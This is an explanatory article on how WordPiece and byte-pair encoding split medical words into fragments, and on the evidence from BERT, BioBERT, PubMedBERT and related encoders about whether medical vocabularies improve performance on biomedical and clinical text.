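# How language models split medical words, and what this does to their reliability on clinical text

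## How a model splits medical words into pieces

Language models process text in units called tokens. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Before training, developers compile a fixed list of tokens, called the vocabulary, from the statistics of a body of text. When that text is general, such as an encyclopedia, the vocabulary contains few medical terms. A word such as "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, then breaks into fragments with no medical meaning of their own. Vocabulary mismatch occurs when words common in the text being read are missing from the model's vocabulary and so get split.

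Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. Some think the fragments hold medical models back and that a vocabulary built from medical text improves them. Others think training lets a model make up for bad splits almost entirely. A third group attributes most failures to unfamiliar writing and unfamiliar settings, and thinks vocabulary plays a small part. The disagreement matters in practice because people use these models on clinical text, which is the notes, letters and reports that staff write during care. Clinical text is often abbreviated, ungrammatical and misspelled, so it reads very differently from biomedical text, which is edited scientific writing such as the research abstracts in the PubMed database.

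Many of the controlled comparisons concern encoders, models that turn text into numerical representations for labelling or classification and do not write text. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018 and on which many medical encoders are based. BERT splits words with a method called WordPiece. OpenAI's early GPT models, which do write text, used a similar method called byte-pair encoding.

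### Why the vocabulary holds parts of words

A neural network stores a separate set of numbers for every entry in its vocabulary, so the vocabulary has to be limited. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) puts the typical limit for translation systems of the time at 30,000 to 50,000 words. A list of that size always leaves out some names, compounds and unusual inflections. A system built on whole words could replace them all with a single "unknown" symbol, which would make every unlisted drug in a medical note look the same.

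Spelling everything out in letters avoids the unknown symbol, but it makes sequences much longer, which slows training and means the network has to carry information over greater distances. Splitting words into parts is a compromise in which common words have their own vocabulary entries and rare words are assembled from pieces. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that vocabularies of 8,000 to 32,000 pieces gave good accuracy and speed in translation. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000.

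Sennrich and colleagues hoped that the pieces would often carry meaning. Among 100 rare words from their German training text, they found 56 compounds, 21 names and a handful of loanwords and regular derivations, most of which a translator could work out from the parts. They acknowledged that their method also splits some words into pieces that mean nothing separately. They expected no benefit from these splits, though the splits didn't seem to do their translation models much harm.

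### Building the vocabulary by merging

Byte-pair encoding began in 1994 as a way to compress files, and Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to split words. The procedure starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats both steps. The developer chooses only the number of merges. In Sennrich and colleagues' small example, the training words are "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", and the first merges produce "low" and a word-final "er". The procedure then splits the unseen word "lower" sensibly into "low" and "er", without a hand-written rule.

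WordPiece, which Google first built for Japanese and Korean speech recognition, works in the same way but picks its merges differently. According to the survey *Between words and characters* (2021), it joins the pair that most raises the probability a simple language model assigns to the training text. Google never released the code for this step. The version below is a reconstruction from Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*, part of a course by the company that distributes much of the open-source software for language models, which calls it a best guess:

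score(a, b) = count of a followed by b ÷ (count of a × count of b)

WordPiece divides a pair's count by the product of its two pieces' counts, so pairs score higher when they occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Hugging Face gives the example of a tiny text containing "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The mark ## shows that a piece continues a word. The pair ##u and ##g occurs 20 times, more than any other, so byte-pair encoding would join it first. But ##u occurs 36 times and ##g 20 times, so the pair's WordPiece score is 20 ÷ (36 × 20), or 1/36. The pair ##g and ##s occurs only 5 times, but ##s appears nowhere else, so the pair's score is 5 ÷ (20 × 5), or 1/20. WordPiece therefore makes ##gs its first new entry.

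The label "WordPiece vocabulary" is used loosely. Hugging Face's library trains such vocabularies with byte-pair encoding because the original procedure is uncertain. The choice of method does seem to affect long technical words somewhat. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) compares several methods on ten sample texts and finds that byte-pair encoding more often cuts words like "electroencephalography" into frequent short pieces, while a method that merges by likelihood keeps longer pieces. The totals across all ten texts were close, however, at 156 tokens for byte-pair encoding and 154 for the exact version of the likelihood method.

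The text used for the counts matters much more than the choice of rule. Neither rule uses a dictionary, so a medical term gets its own entry only if it appears often enough in that text. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2021) lists terms that BERT's general vocabulary contains, including "diabetes", "leukemia", "insulin" and "lithium". "Hypertension" is not in the vocabulary, but it splits harmlessly into "hyper" and "tension". BERT splits "lymphoma" into l, ##ym, ##ph, ##oma, and the enzyme name "acetyltransferase" into seven pieces.

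### Splitting a new word

Once the vocabulary is built, WordPiece keeps only the finished list and discards the record of merges. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the tokenizer then splits new text. It first cuts the text at spaces and punctuation, so a dose written "1.3 mg" becomes four units ("1", ".", "3" and "mg") before any word is split. For each word, it looks for the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, cuts there, and repeats with the remainder until nothing is left.

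Take a toy vocabulary of ten entries: n, na, ##l, ##lo, ##o, ##x, ##xon, ##n, ##one and ##e. "Naloxone" goes through four rounds.

| Text still to split | Tried and not found | Longest match |
|---|---|---|
| naloxone | naloxone, naloxon, naloxo, nalox, nalo, nal | na |
| ##loxone | ##loxone, ##loxon, ##loxo, ##lox | ##lo |
| ##xone | ##xone | ##xon |
| ##e | (none) | ##e |

The result, na, ##lo, ##xon, ##e, is the split that Gu and colleagues report for the real BERT. The toy list also contains ##one, a plausible ending for a drug name, but the tokenizer does not use it because ##xon has already matched the "o" and the "n", and the procedure does not revise earlier splits.

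Byte-pair encoding splits a new word by applying its merges in the order it learned them, so the two methods can split the same word differently even with identical pieces. Using the entries from the "hug" example, Hugging Face shows that WordPiece splits "hugs" into hug and ##s, while byte-pair encoding would give hu and ##gs. If a character is missing from the vocabulary, WordPiece replaces the whole word with the unknown symbol, while byte-pair encoding replaces only that character. This seldom affects medical English, because a vocabulary that contains every individual letter can spell out any word.

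Gu and colleagues trained the encoder PubMedBERT with a vocabulary built from PubMed abstracts. That vocabulary includes "naloxone", so the first candidate matches and the word stays whole. SciBERT, whose vocabulary comes from scientific papers in medicine and computer science, falls in between, splitting the word into nal, ##oxo and ##ne.

### How medical words are built

These splits look especially clumsy because medical vocabulary has a regular structure. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su (2023) point out in *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* that health professionals deliberately coined many of their terms by joining Greek and Latin parts with fixed meanings. "Nephrectomy", for example, combines nephr- (kidney) and -ectomy (surgical removal). A joining "-o-" usually appears between two consonants, as in nephr-o-pathy (kidney disease), and drops out before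 a vowel, so the word is "nephrectomy" rather than "nephroectomy". Students who learn the parts and the joining rules can work out words they have never seen.

BERT's tokenizer splits "nephrectomy" into ne, ##ph, ##re, ##ct, ##omy. The 're' token combines the last letter of "nephr-" (kidney) with the first letter of "-ectomy" (removal). It splits drug names in the same way. Panayi, Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of a prototype machine learning tool to semi-automate data extraction*, give the example of the steroid "dexamethasone". A chemist would read the name as dexa-meth-a-sone, but the tokenizer splits it into dex, ##ame, ##tha, ##son, ##e.

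A medical vocabulary does not restore the division of words into meaningful parts. PubMedBERT keeps "nephrectomy" as one token, so the model has to learn the word's connection to the kidney and to surgery from the sentences where it occurs. It also splits some rarer words in the wrong place. "Nephroblastoma", a kidney cancer, becomes nephr and ##oblastoma, which leaves the joining "o" on the wrong side. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues also found that the vocabulary lacks some meaningful units, such as "onco" for cancer, and that some splits cut through a unit, such as neuroprot and ##ectant for "neuroprotectant". By their measure, neither vocabulary comes close to dividing words the way people do.

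BERT's fragments still show some regularity. "Nephropathy", "nephrectomy" and "nephroblastoma" all begin with ne, ##ph and then a fragment starting with "r". A model that sees enough such words could in principle learn that this sequence relates to kidneys. Whether it does depends on how the model then processes the fragments.

### From fragments to vectors

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The standard BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses 768 numbers per token. It forms the starting vector by adding one vector for the token itself, one for its position in the sequence, and one for its segment (the first or second of two sentences read together).

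At this point a fragment knows nothing of its word. BERT has one entry for ##ph and therefore one token component, which serves equally for the kidney disease "nephropathy" and the cancer "lymphoma". The mechanism that tells them apart is attention. In each layer, the network computes for every token a set of weights over all the tokens in the text, and builds the token's new vector as a weighted sum:

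new vector of token i = sum over all tokens j of (weight of j for i) × (transformed vector of j)

The weights depend on the vectors, so training can teach the network to link ##xon strongly to na, ##lo and ##e. The sum can also include other words in the sentence, such as "overdose" or "opioid", that narrow down what the fragments could mean. The standard BERT repeats this process through 12 layers. By the last layer, each fragment's vector can reflect the whole word and its context.

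A model can use attention to combine the pieces of "naloxone", but it has to learn how from examples. Splitting words also uses more tokens. BERT accepts at most 512, so a note full of drug names that each split into four pieces reaches the limit in fewer words than a note made of everyday words.

### Masked-word training

BERT learns its vectors and weights by filling in blanks. Devlin and colleagues select 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, and the network has to predict the originals from the surrounding text. They replace 80% of the selected tokens with a special blank symbol and 10% with a random token, and leave the remaining 10% unchanged. They use this mixture because the blank symbol never appears in real use, so a network trained only on blanks would be badly prepared for text without them. Training reduces the cross-entropy, a penalty that is larger when the model gives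 the correct token a lower probability. BERT is also trained on a second task, predicting whether one sentence followed another in the source.

No one has to label the text for this kind of training, so there can be a huge amount of it. BERT was trained on about 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books.

Splitting can weaken fill-in-the-blank training. If only ##xon is hidden in naloxone (na, ##lo, ##xon, ##e), the model can complete the spelling from the other pieces without using any connection between the drug and overdoses. Gu and colleagues note that a partly hidden word is fairly easy to guess. They trained PubMedBERT with whole-word masking, which hides every piece of a word if it hides one, so the model has to rely on the rest of the sentence. Comparisons between encoders sometimes fail to separate the effect of whole-word masking from the effect of vocabulary.

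### Fine-tuning, tasks and scores

A model that can fill in blanks needs fine-tuning before it can find drug names or answer questions. Fine-tuning is the last stage of training and uses labelled examples of one task. The developer adds a small output layer on top of the network and trains it together with all the existing weights. Fine-tuning took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour per task on a single specialised processor, whereas the medical encoders below took days or weeks to pretrain.

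Three tasks come up repeatedly in the medical literature:

- Named entity recognition marks the words in a text that name diseases, drugs or other entities.
- Relation extraction decides whether and how two such entities are connected, for example whether one drug interacts with another.
- Inference takes two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The usual medical test set, MedNLI, draws on hospital notes.

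Word splitting affects named entity recognition and relation extraction differently. In named entity recognition, the model labels each word, and a split word has several vectors that could be used to choose the label. Panayi and colleagues follow the original BERT recipe and use only the vector of the first piece. For "naloxone" that is the vector of "na", so information about the drug has to reach that one vector through attention. In relation extraction, developers commonly replace the two names in question with stand-ins such as @DRUG$ or @GENE$, so that the model cannot memorise which pairs go together. The splitting of those two names then cannot affect the result, though the other medical words in the sentence are still split.

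Most of these studies report an F1 score. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true items that it found. F1 is their harmonic mean, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a set of notes contains 100 drug names, and a model marks 80 passages as drugs, 60 of them correctly. Precision is 75, recall is 60, and F1 is about 66.7. Most of the encoder studies use a strict version of the score for entity recognition, which gives a model no credit for marking only half of a two-word disease name. Panayi and colleagues accept partial overlaps, so their scores are not comparable with strict ones. Studies usually report inference results as accuracy, the percentage of correct answers.

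### Which encoders share BERT's vocabulary

Between 2019 and 2021, several groups adapted BERT to medicine in one of two ways. Some used continued pretraining, training the finished BERT further on medical text with its original vocabulary. Others pretrained a model from scratch, starting with random weights, which let them build a new vocabulary first.

| Encoder | Training text | Source of vocabulary | Starting weights |
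|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | English Wikipedia and books, 3.3 billion words | Wikipedia and books | Random |
| BioBERT | PubMed abstracts, 4.5 billion words; some versions add full articles | BERT's | BERT |
| ClinicalBERT | About 2 million hospital notes, 0.5 billion words | BERT's | BioBERT; another version starts from BERT |
| BlueBERT | PubMed abstracts, over 4 billion words, and hospital notes, over 0.5 billion | BERT's | BERT |
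| SciBERT | 1.14 million scientific papers, 82% biomedical and 18% computer science | The same papers | Random |
| PubMedBERT | 14 million PubMed abstracts, about 3 billion words | PubMed abstracts | Random |

The hospital notes come from MIMIC-III, a research database. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues, who made ClinicalBERT, acknowledge in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019) that the database covers the intensive care unit of a single institution.

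BioBERT, ClinicalBERT and BlueBERT reuse the list of tokens that Google compiled from Wikipedia and books. ClinicalBERT was trained further on two million clinical notes, which will have shifted its vectors for na, ##lo, ##xon and ##e, but it still receives "naloxone" as those four pieces. Further training changes the vector for each token but not the list itself, so you can tell little from a model's name about how it splits words.

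Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *BioBERT*, chose to keep BERT's vocabulary rather than build a biomedical one, for two reasons. Keeping it let them reuse BERT's trained weights and made the two models interchangeable. They also argued that the existing pieces can represent any new word, and that training could then adapt those pieces to medicine. They give the example of "immunoglobulin", which BERT's vocabulary splits into I, ##mm, ##uno, ##g, ##lo, ##bul, ##in. Peng, Yan and Lu (2019), who made BlueBERT, were less sure. In *Transfer Learning in Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, they noted that entity recognition relies heavily on tokenization and that a custom tokenizer might improve their results, but they did not test one.

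In *SciBERT*, Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) built a token list from scientific papers. It was the same size as BERT's, but only 42% of the tokens overlapped. Training from scratch with the new list took a week, two days longer than continuing from BERT with the old one, so the extra computing was modest in their case. The bigger drawback is losing everything BERT had already learned from general text, because its vectors belong to its own tokens and a new token has no vector to start from.

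Later developers have tried both routes and a mixture of the two. *MedicalBERT* (2025) describes an encoder that starts from BERT's weights but uses a vocabulary learned from PubMed. Its developers had to align this vocabulary with BERT's existing vectors. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes DoctoBERT, which has its own list of 50,368 tokens drawn from medical web pages and documents. A longer list leaves fewer words to split but requires a larger table of vectors.

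None of the six encoders in the table has a vocabulary built from clinical notes. PubMedBERT's vocabulary reflects edited journal abstracts, where "naloxone" is common but hospital shorthand is not. Even PubMedBERT, the most medical of the six, can therefore split a term that doctors use daily but researchers seldom print into several pieces.

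## The case that a general vocabulary holds medical models back

Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research made the best-known case against general vocabularies when they built PubMedBERT in 2020. Medicine has enough text of its own for a developer to discard BERT's weights and vocabulary, since PubMed holds over 30 million abstracts and gains more than a million a year. Most developers at the time assumed that a medical model should start from a general one because extra text could only help. Gu and colleagues accepted this only for fields with little text of their own. In a blog post about the work, they wrote that PubMedBERT treats medical terms as "first-class citizens", whereas BERT has whole entries only for the most frequent ones.

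Gu and colleagues object to continued pretraining because a model that continues from BERT inherits both a list of tokens that represents medicine badly and weights fitted to general text. Further training may never fully undo that poor starting point. Later writers tend to stress the vocabulary. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, summarise the argument as saying that vocabulary mismatch is the main bottleneck. Gu and colleagues themselves called it "a major disadvantage" and proposed several ways it could do harm.

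### Capacity spent on reassembling words

According to Gu and colleagues, a general vocabulary forces BERT to use capacity and training effort to build medical terms out of fragments. BERT splits "naloxone" into na, ##lo, ##xon and ##e, and whatever part of its roughly 110 million weights is used to learn that these pieces together name a drug is not available for learning what the drug does. PubMedBERT has a single vector for "naloxone" from the start, so it can use all of its layers to process the rest of the sentence.

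Gu and colleagues did not measure this effect, but later research on generative models shows that they do reassemble split words during processing. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took the vector of a split word's last fragment after each layer and inserted it into a prompt for the model to repeat the word. In most cases the model could produce the whole word from a vector taken after three to five layers, though some words needed up to 15. For 22.6% of the split words they tried in Meta's Llama 2, the model could not produce the word from any layer's vector.

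*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) found that twelve models do most of the rebuilding of split words in the first 6% to 30% of their layers. The researchers took words that each model normally reads as one token, split them artificially, and compared the results with the unsplit words. The harm depended on the split. Llama 2 handled "advanced" well when it was split into "ad" and "vanced". When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word. The researchers then ranked all the splits by how well the model had rebuilt the word. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the unsplit word 78% of the time in the best fifth of splits and 24% of the time in the worst fifth.

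So reassembly takes up layers and sometimes fails, as the capacity argument requires. But Llama 2 is far larger than BERT and reads text in one direction only, so the figures may not apply to BERT. A model may also have more layers than it needs. Tinn, Cheng and colleagues (2021) removed the top six of PubMedBERT's 12 layers in *Fine-Tuning Large Neural Language Models for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, a follow-up from the same Microsoft group. Entity recognition scores fell by only 0.4 to 2.5 points, while relation extraction fell by 3 to 5 and one question-answering test by 13.6. If reassembly leaves a model with too little capacity, scores should therefore fall much more in relation extraction and question answering than in finding the names of drugs and diseases.

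### Partly hidden words that are too easy to guess

Google's developers noticed that splitting words weakens fill-in-the-blank training. Their release notes for BERT, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), include a May 2019 entry introducing whole-word masking, which hides all the pieces of a word together. Hiding them separately had made the task too "easy" for split words. The change left the share of hidden tokens the same. When Google retrained its large lower-case BERT this way, with the same text and vocabulary, F1 on a general question-answering test rose from 91.0 to 92.8.

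The original procedure should work less well on medical text because more of the words are split. If each token has a 15% chance of selection, all four pieces of "naloxone" are selected together about once in 2,000 appearances (0.15 to the fourth power). In nearly half of the word's appearances, some pieces are selected and the others remain as clues to the spelling.

Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2020), in *PMI-Masking*, tested the effect on general English by shrinking BERT's vocabulary so that more words split. With 30,000 entries, the average word took 1.08 tokens, and F1 on a question-answering test was almost the same for masking separate pieces (79.3) and masking whole words (79.7). With 10,000 entries and 1.22 tokens per word, the scores were 77.8 and 79.5. With 2,000 entries and 2.06 tokens per word, they were 72.8 and 77.6. Shrinking the vocabulary from 30,000 to 2,000 entries therefore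 lowered F1 by 6.5 points under the original masking of separate pieces, but by only 2.1 under whole-word masking.

This is good evidence that splitting can damage a model. It also shows that a developer can avoid about two thirds of the damage without changing the vocabulary. Levine and colleagues' two smaller vocabularies made text 13% and 91% longer than the full one did. The medical case falls between them, since BERT's vocabulary makes text in the medical test sets below 17% to 40% longer than a PubMed vocabulary does. The comparison is rough, though, because shrinking a vocabulary splits words of all kinds, whereas the extra splits in medical text fall largely on the technical terms that matter most.

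### Longer inputs and the 512-token limit

Each extra fragment also takes up room in the input. Gu and colleagues counted the average number of tokens per input under both vocabularies:

| Test set | Task | BERT's vocabulary | PubMed vocabulary | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5 | Marking drugs and diseases | 35.9 | 28.0 | 28% |
| ChemProt | Chemical–protein relations | 75.4 | 55.5 | 36% |
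| DDI | Drug–drug interactions | 106.0 | 75.9 | 40% |
| PubMedQA | Questions about an abstract | 343.1 | 293.0 | 17% |
| BioASQ | Yes/no questions with reference text | 702.4 | 541.4 | 30% |

They argue that shorter inputs make learning easier, presumably because attention covers fewer tokens and related words are closer together. That would have to be the main benefit for the drug interaction task, because they allowed 256 tokens per input and an average sentence fits easily within that limit under either vocabulary.

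BioASQ is different because its average input exceeds BERT's 512-token limit. The reference text follows the question, so cutting the input to 512 tokens removes the end of the reference text. With BERT's vocabulary, an input of average length loses its last 190 tokens, or 27%. With the PubMed vocabulary, the same input takes 541 tokens and loses 29, or 5%. If the sentence needed to answer the question is three quarters of the way through, a model with BERT's vocabulary would miss it, while a model with the PubMed vocabulary would read it. Input lengths vary, so some inputs fit within the limit with both vocabularies and others exceed it with both.

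Newer encoders have largely removed this problem. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025) starts from ModernBERT, a general encoder that has a vocabulary of 50,368 tokens and accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. Even with BERT's vocabulary, an average BioASQ input would use less than a tenth of that input limit.

The old limit on input length may still lower PubMedBERT's scores on long documents. On a test of identifying patients' conditions from hospital notes, Touchent and de la Clergerie report 52.0 for PubMedBERT and 60.7 for BioClinical ModernBERT. But plain ModernBERT, which processes just as much of each note, scored only 48.4, so the newer medical model's lead must owe a good deal to its training text as well as to its longer input.

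### Attention to the wrong words

Splitting words into fragments may also make it harder for a model to learn useful attention patterns. Gu and colleagues give two examples that BioBERT gets wrong and PubMedBERT gets right. One contains the gene name "epithelial-restricted with serine box", and the other describes a chemical that activates a protein. BioBERT splits the relevant words into fragments. Gu and colleagues plotted the attention weights near the top of each network, and they credit PubMedBERT's vocabulary with letting it learn better attention patterns.

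This is the weakest part of the case. Two chosen examples can't show how often such errors happen. The models also differ in their starting weights and training text, and either difference could have changed their attention patterns.

### The BLURB benchmark

Gu and colleagues assembled the Biomedical Language Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark (BLURB) to compare encoders fairly. Earlier groups had each chosen their own tests. BLUE, from Peng and colleagues, was the closest to a common set, but it had no question answering and mixed research abstracts with hospital notes. BLURB uses only tasks based on PubMed, so its scores don't measure how a vocabulary performs on clinical text.

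BLURB has 13 datasets in six task types. The overall score averages the datasets within each type and then averages the six types. Gu and colleagues chose this method because entity recognition has so many datasets that a simple average would give it too much influence.

| Task type | Datasets | Size of test set | Weight of each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | BC5-chem, BC5-disease, NCBI-disease, BC2GM, JNLPBA | 960 to 8,662 | 1/30 |
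| Marking participants, treatments and outcomes in trial abstracts | EBM PICO | 16,364 | 1/6 |
| Relation extraction | ChemProt, DDI, GAD | 534 to 15,745 | 1/18 |
| Sentence similarity | BIOSSES | 20 | 1/6 |
| Document classification | HoC | 371 | 1/6 |
| Question answering | PubMedQA, BioASQ | 500 and 140 | 1/12 |

The method gives small datasets a lot of influence. The 20 sentence pairs in BIOSSES count as much as all five entity recognition datasets together. One BioASQ question changes the score on that test by 0.71 points and the overall score by 0.06. Gu and colleagues averaged ten fine-tuning runs for the three smallest datasets and five for the rest. This reduces the effect of chance in fine-tuning, but not the uncertainty that comes from testing on so few examples.

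They fine-tuned every encoder in the same way and obtained these scores:

| Encoder | Vocabulary built from | BLURB score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Wikipedia and books | 76.11 |
| BlueBERT | Wikipedia and books | 76.27 |
| ClinicalBERT | Wikipedia and books | 77.29 |
| SciBERT | Scientific papers | 78.86 |
| BioBERT | Wikipedia and books | 80.34 |
| PubMedBERT | PubMed abstracts | 81.16 |

PubMedBERT came first overall and beat BioBERT on 11 of the 13 datasets. RoBERTa, a general encoder, scored lower, at 76.46, even though it was trained on ten times as much text as BERT. These results support Gu and colleagues' main recommendation to train from scratch on medical text when there is enough of it.

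The results are weaker evidence that the vocabulary itself helps. PubMedBERT scores 5.05 points higher than BERT, but BioBERT scores 4.23 points higher than BERT with the same vocabulary as BERT. ClinicalBERT, which started from BioBERT, lost about three points after further training on hospital notes. SciBERT has a more medical vocabulary than BioBERT but scored 1.48 points lower. The training text clearly affects these scores a lot. PubMedBERT scores only 0.82 points higher than BioBERT, and the two differ in much more than their vocabularies.

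### The vocabulary comparison

Gu and colleagues therefore trained more models, varying the vocabulary and the masking. With whole-word masking, a model using BERT's vocabulary scored 79.96 and PubMedBERT scored 81.16, a gain of 1.20. When they masked pieces separately, the scores were 79.16 and 79.62, a gain of 0.46.

That pattern fits poorly with the idea that partly hidden words explain the harm. If they did, whole-word masking should help more with BERT's vocabulary, which splits more medical words, and the PubMed vocabulary should help most when pieces are masked separately. But whole-word masking added 0.80 points with BERT's vocabulary and 1.54 with the PubMed vocabulary. When pieces were masked separately, the PubMed vocabulary gave lower scores than BERT's on all five entity recognition datasets.

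Gu and colleagues do not break down the 1.20-point gain by task, so I calculated the breakdown below from their published scores. Each task type makes up one sixth of the overall score, so its contribution to the overall gain is its own gain divided by six. The last two columns use unrounded averages.

| Task type | BERT's vocabulary | PubMed vocabulary | Difference | Contribution to the overall score |
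|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | 85.96 | 86.08 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Trial abstracts | 73.52 | 73.38 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Relation extraction | 80.57 | 81.19 | +0.61 | +0.10 |
| Sentence similarity | 91.79 | 92.30 | +0.51 | +0.09 |
| Document classification | 81.74 | 82.32 | +0.58 | +0.10 |
| Question answering | 66.17 | 71.70 | +5.54 | +0.92 |

Entity recognition, the task that seems most exposed to badly split names, improved by about 0.1 points. Question answering supplied about 0.9 of the 1.20, and nearly all of that came from one dataset. PubMedQA barely moved, from 55.92 to 55.84, while BioASQ rose from 76.41 to 87.56:

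BioASQ's contribution = (87.56 − 76.41) ÷ 2 datasets ÷ 6 task types = 0.93

On a test of 140 questions, a rise of 11.15 points means about 16 more correct answers. Without BioASQ, the overall gain would shrink from 1.20 to about 0.27.

The BioASQ gap probably reflects more than chance in which questions were chosen. It is more than twice its standard error, which is about 4.5 points if the two models' answers are treated as independent. The 512-token limit is a plausible explanation, since BioASQ inputs exceed it and average PubMedQA inputs do not.

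But BioASQ scores also vary widely when the vocabulary stays the same. With the PubMed vocabulary, Gu and colleagues got 78.51 when they masked pieces separately, 79.43 when they halved the training time and 83.43 when they added full articles to the training text. Tinn and colleagues got 83.57 just by leaving out BERT's next-sentence task. BioBERT scored 84.14, higher than any of these, even though its general vocabulary should cut off more of the text. Neither the vocabulary nor the cut-off can fully explain PubMedBERT's score of 87.56.

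### Vocabulary and starting weights changed together

A more basic problem is that the 1.20 points may not come from the vocabulary. Gu and colleagues made the model with BERT's vocabulary by continuing from BERT's weights, while PubMedBERT started from random ones. The two models therefore differ in both vocabulary and starting weights, the two things Gu and colleagues object to in continued pretraining, and we can't tell from the score which one mattered.

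Gu and colleagues also trained a model on general text and then on PubMed, as BioBERT's developers had done, but used the PubMed vocabulary throughout. It scored 80.03, slightly below BioBERT's 80.34. They took this as evidence that general text doesn't help even with a medical vocabulary, but it also suggests that the medical vocabulary brought no overall benefit.

This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary, because the models were trained differently. Lee and colleagues trained BioBERT on 4.5 billion words of PubMed, kept capital letters and used 192 passages per training step. Gu and colleagues used 3.2 billion words after removing short abstracts, lowercased the text and normally used 8,192 passages per step. The result also depends on question answering, as the 1.20-point gain did. The model with the PubMed vocabulary beat BioBERT on 10 of the 13 datasets but fell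 behind overall because it did worse on PubMedQA and BioASQ. Without question answering, it would lead by about 0.7 points on average across the other five task types.

The relevant scores are easier to compare side by side:

| Model | Vocabulary | Order of training | BLURB score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | BERT's | General text, then PubMed | 80.34 |
| Gu and colleagues' model continued from BERT | BERT's | General text, then PubMed | 79.96 |
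| Their model with general text first | PubMed | General text, then PubMed | 80.03 |
| Their model with half the training | PubMed | PubMed only | 80.23 |
| PubMedBERT | PubMed | PubMed only | 81.16 |

The models in the second and third rows may be the fairest pair for judging vocabulary, though Gu and colleagues do not compare them directly. The same group trained both on PubMed after general text, and their scores differ by only 0.07 points. PubMedBERT uses the same vocabulary as the third-row model but skips the general text, and it scores 1.13 points higher. Skipping the general text could therefore account for nearly all of the 1.20-point gap between the second-row model and PubMedBERT. The second- and third-row models aren't perfectly matched, because one began with Google's finished BERT and the other needed new general training to suit its new tokens.

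A proper test would train two models from random weights on the same medical text, changing only the vocabulary. Later studies came closer to this. One of them, *The Word and the Way* (2026), found that the benefit of a medical vocabulary in German depends heavily on the task.

### Stability in larger models

Tinn and colleagues added the argument that medical vocabularies make fine-tuning more reliable. Large encoders often train badly when a task has only a few hundred labelled examples. With the same basic fine-tuning, a 24-layer PubMedBERT averaged 77.8 on the two question-answering datasets, while the large BioBERT averaged 60.9. With the best stabilising method for each task, PubMedBERT scored 82.86 on BLURB and BioBERT scored 80.09. They suggest that PubMedBERT's robustness comes from its medical vocabulary and pretraining.

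Two findings weaken the vocabulary half of that explanation. Tinn and colleagues trained another large model only on PubMed, this time using ELECTRA, an objective in which the model spots replaced words. It averaged only 67.6 on question answering before stabilisation, so training on medical text alone did not guarantee stability. The large BioBERT also has a custom vocabulary of 30,000 entries, unlike the standard version, according to BioBERT's release notes, *biobert pretrained*, so its instability is poor evidence against BERT's token list.

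Fine-tuning mattered more than the disputed gain from vocabulary. Tinn and colleagues raised the original PubMedBERT's score from 81.16 to 82.75 by choosing better settings for each task, without new pretraining. The gain was 1.59 points, compared with 1.20 from changing the vocabulary and starting weights together.

PubMedBERT nevertheless remains competitive with newer models. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) found that it still had the best scores on two entity recognition datasets and one classification dataset, ahead of encoders with newer designs and up to three times as many weights. They attribute its strength on short texts to its training on the whole of PubMed. Its vocabulary may also have contributed, but they did not test that separately.

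## The case that models make up for badly split words

BERT's tokenizer splits "naloxone" into the same four fragments every time. The fragments mean nothing on their own, but a model can learn what the whole sequence refers to if it appears often enough in training, just as people learn words made of individually meaningless letters. Where the word is split then matters little.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues came to this view after predicting that splitting medical terms into meaningful parts would produce a better encoder, especially for finding and identifying the names of diseases and drugs. They built a vocabulary that split terms this way and found almost no difference.

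### Scoring splits against meaningful word parts

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues first measured how badly existing tokenizers divide medical words. They took the reference answers from a competition described in *The SIGMORPHON 2022 Shared Task on Morpheme Segmentation* (Batsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022). Its dataset contains over half a million English words divided into meaningful parts, largely from the online dictionary Wiktionary. About a tenth of these words also appear often in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large database of medical concepts and their names. They scored the tokenizers on 4,112 of these medical words.

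The score is an F1. Precision is the share of the tokenizer's pieces that exactly match a reference part, and recall is the share of reference parts that the tokenizer produces. For example, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues would ideally divide "nephroblastoma" into nephr, o and blastoma. PubMedBERT's tokenizer produces nephr and ##oblastoma. One of its two pieces matches one of the three reference parts, so precision is 50, recall is 33.3 and F1 is 40. BERT's tokenizer splits the word into ne, ##ph, ##ro, ##bla, ##sto and ##ma, and scores zero.

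| Method of splitting | F1 on medical words |
|---|---|
| BERT's tokenizer | 16.2 |
| PubMedBERT's tokenizer | 19.2 |
| The new tokenizer, BioVocabBERT | 48.5 |
| A character-reading model trained on the reference divisions | 74.1 |

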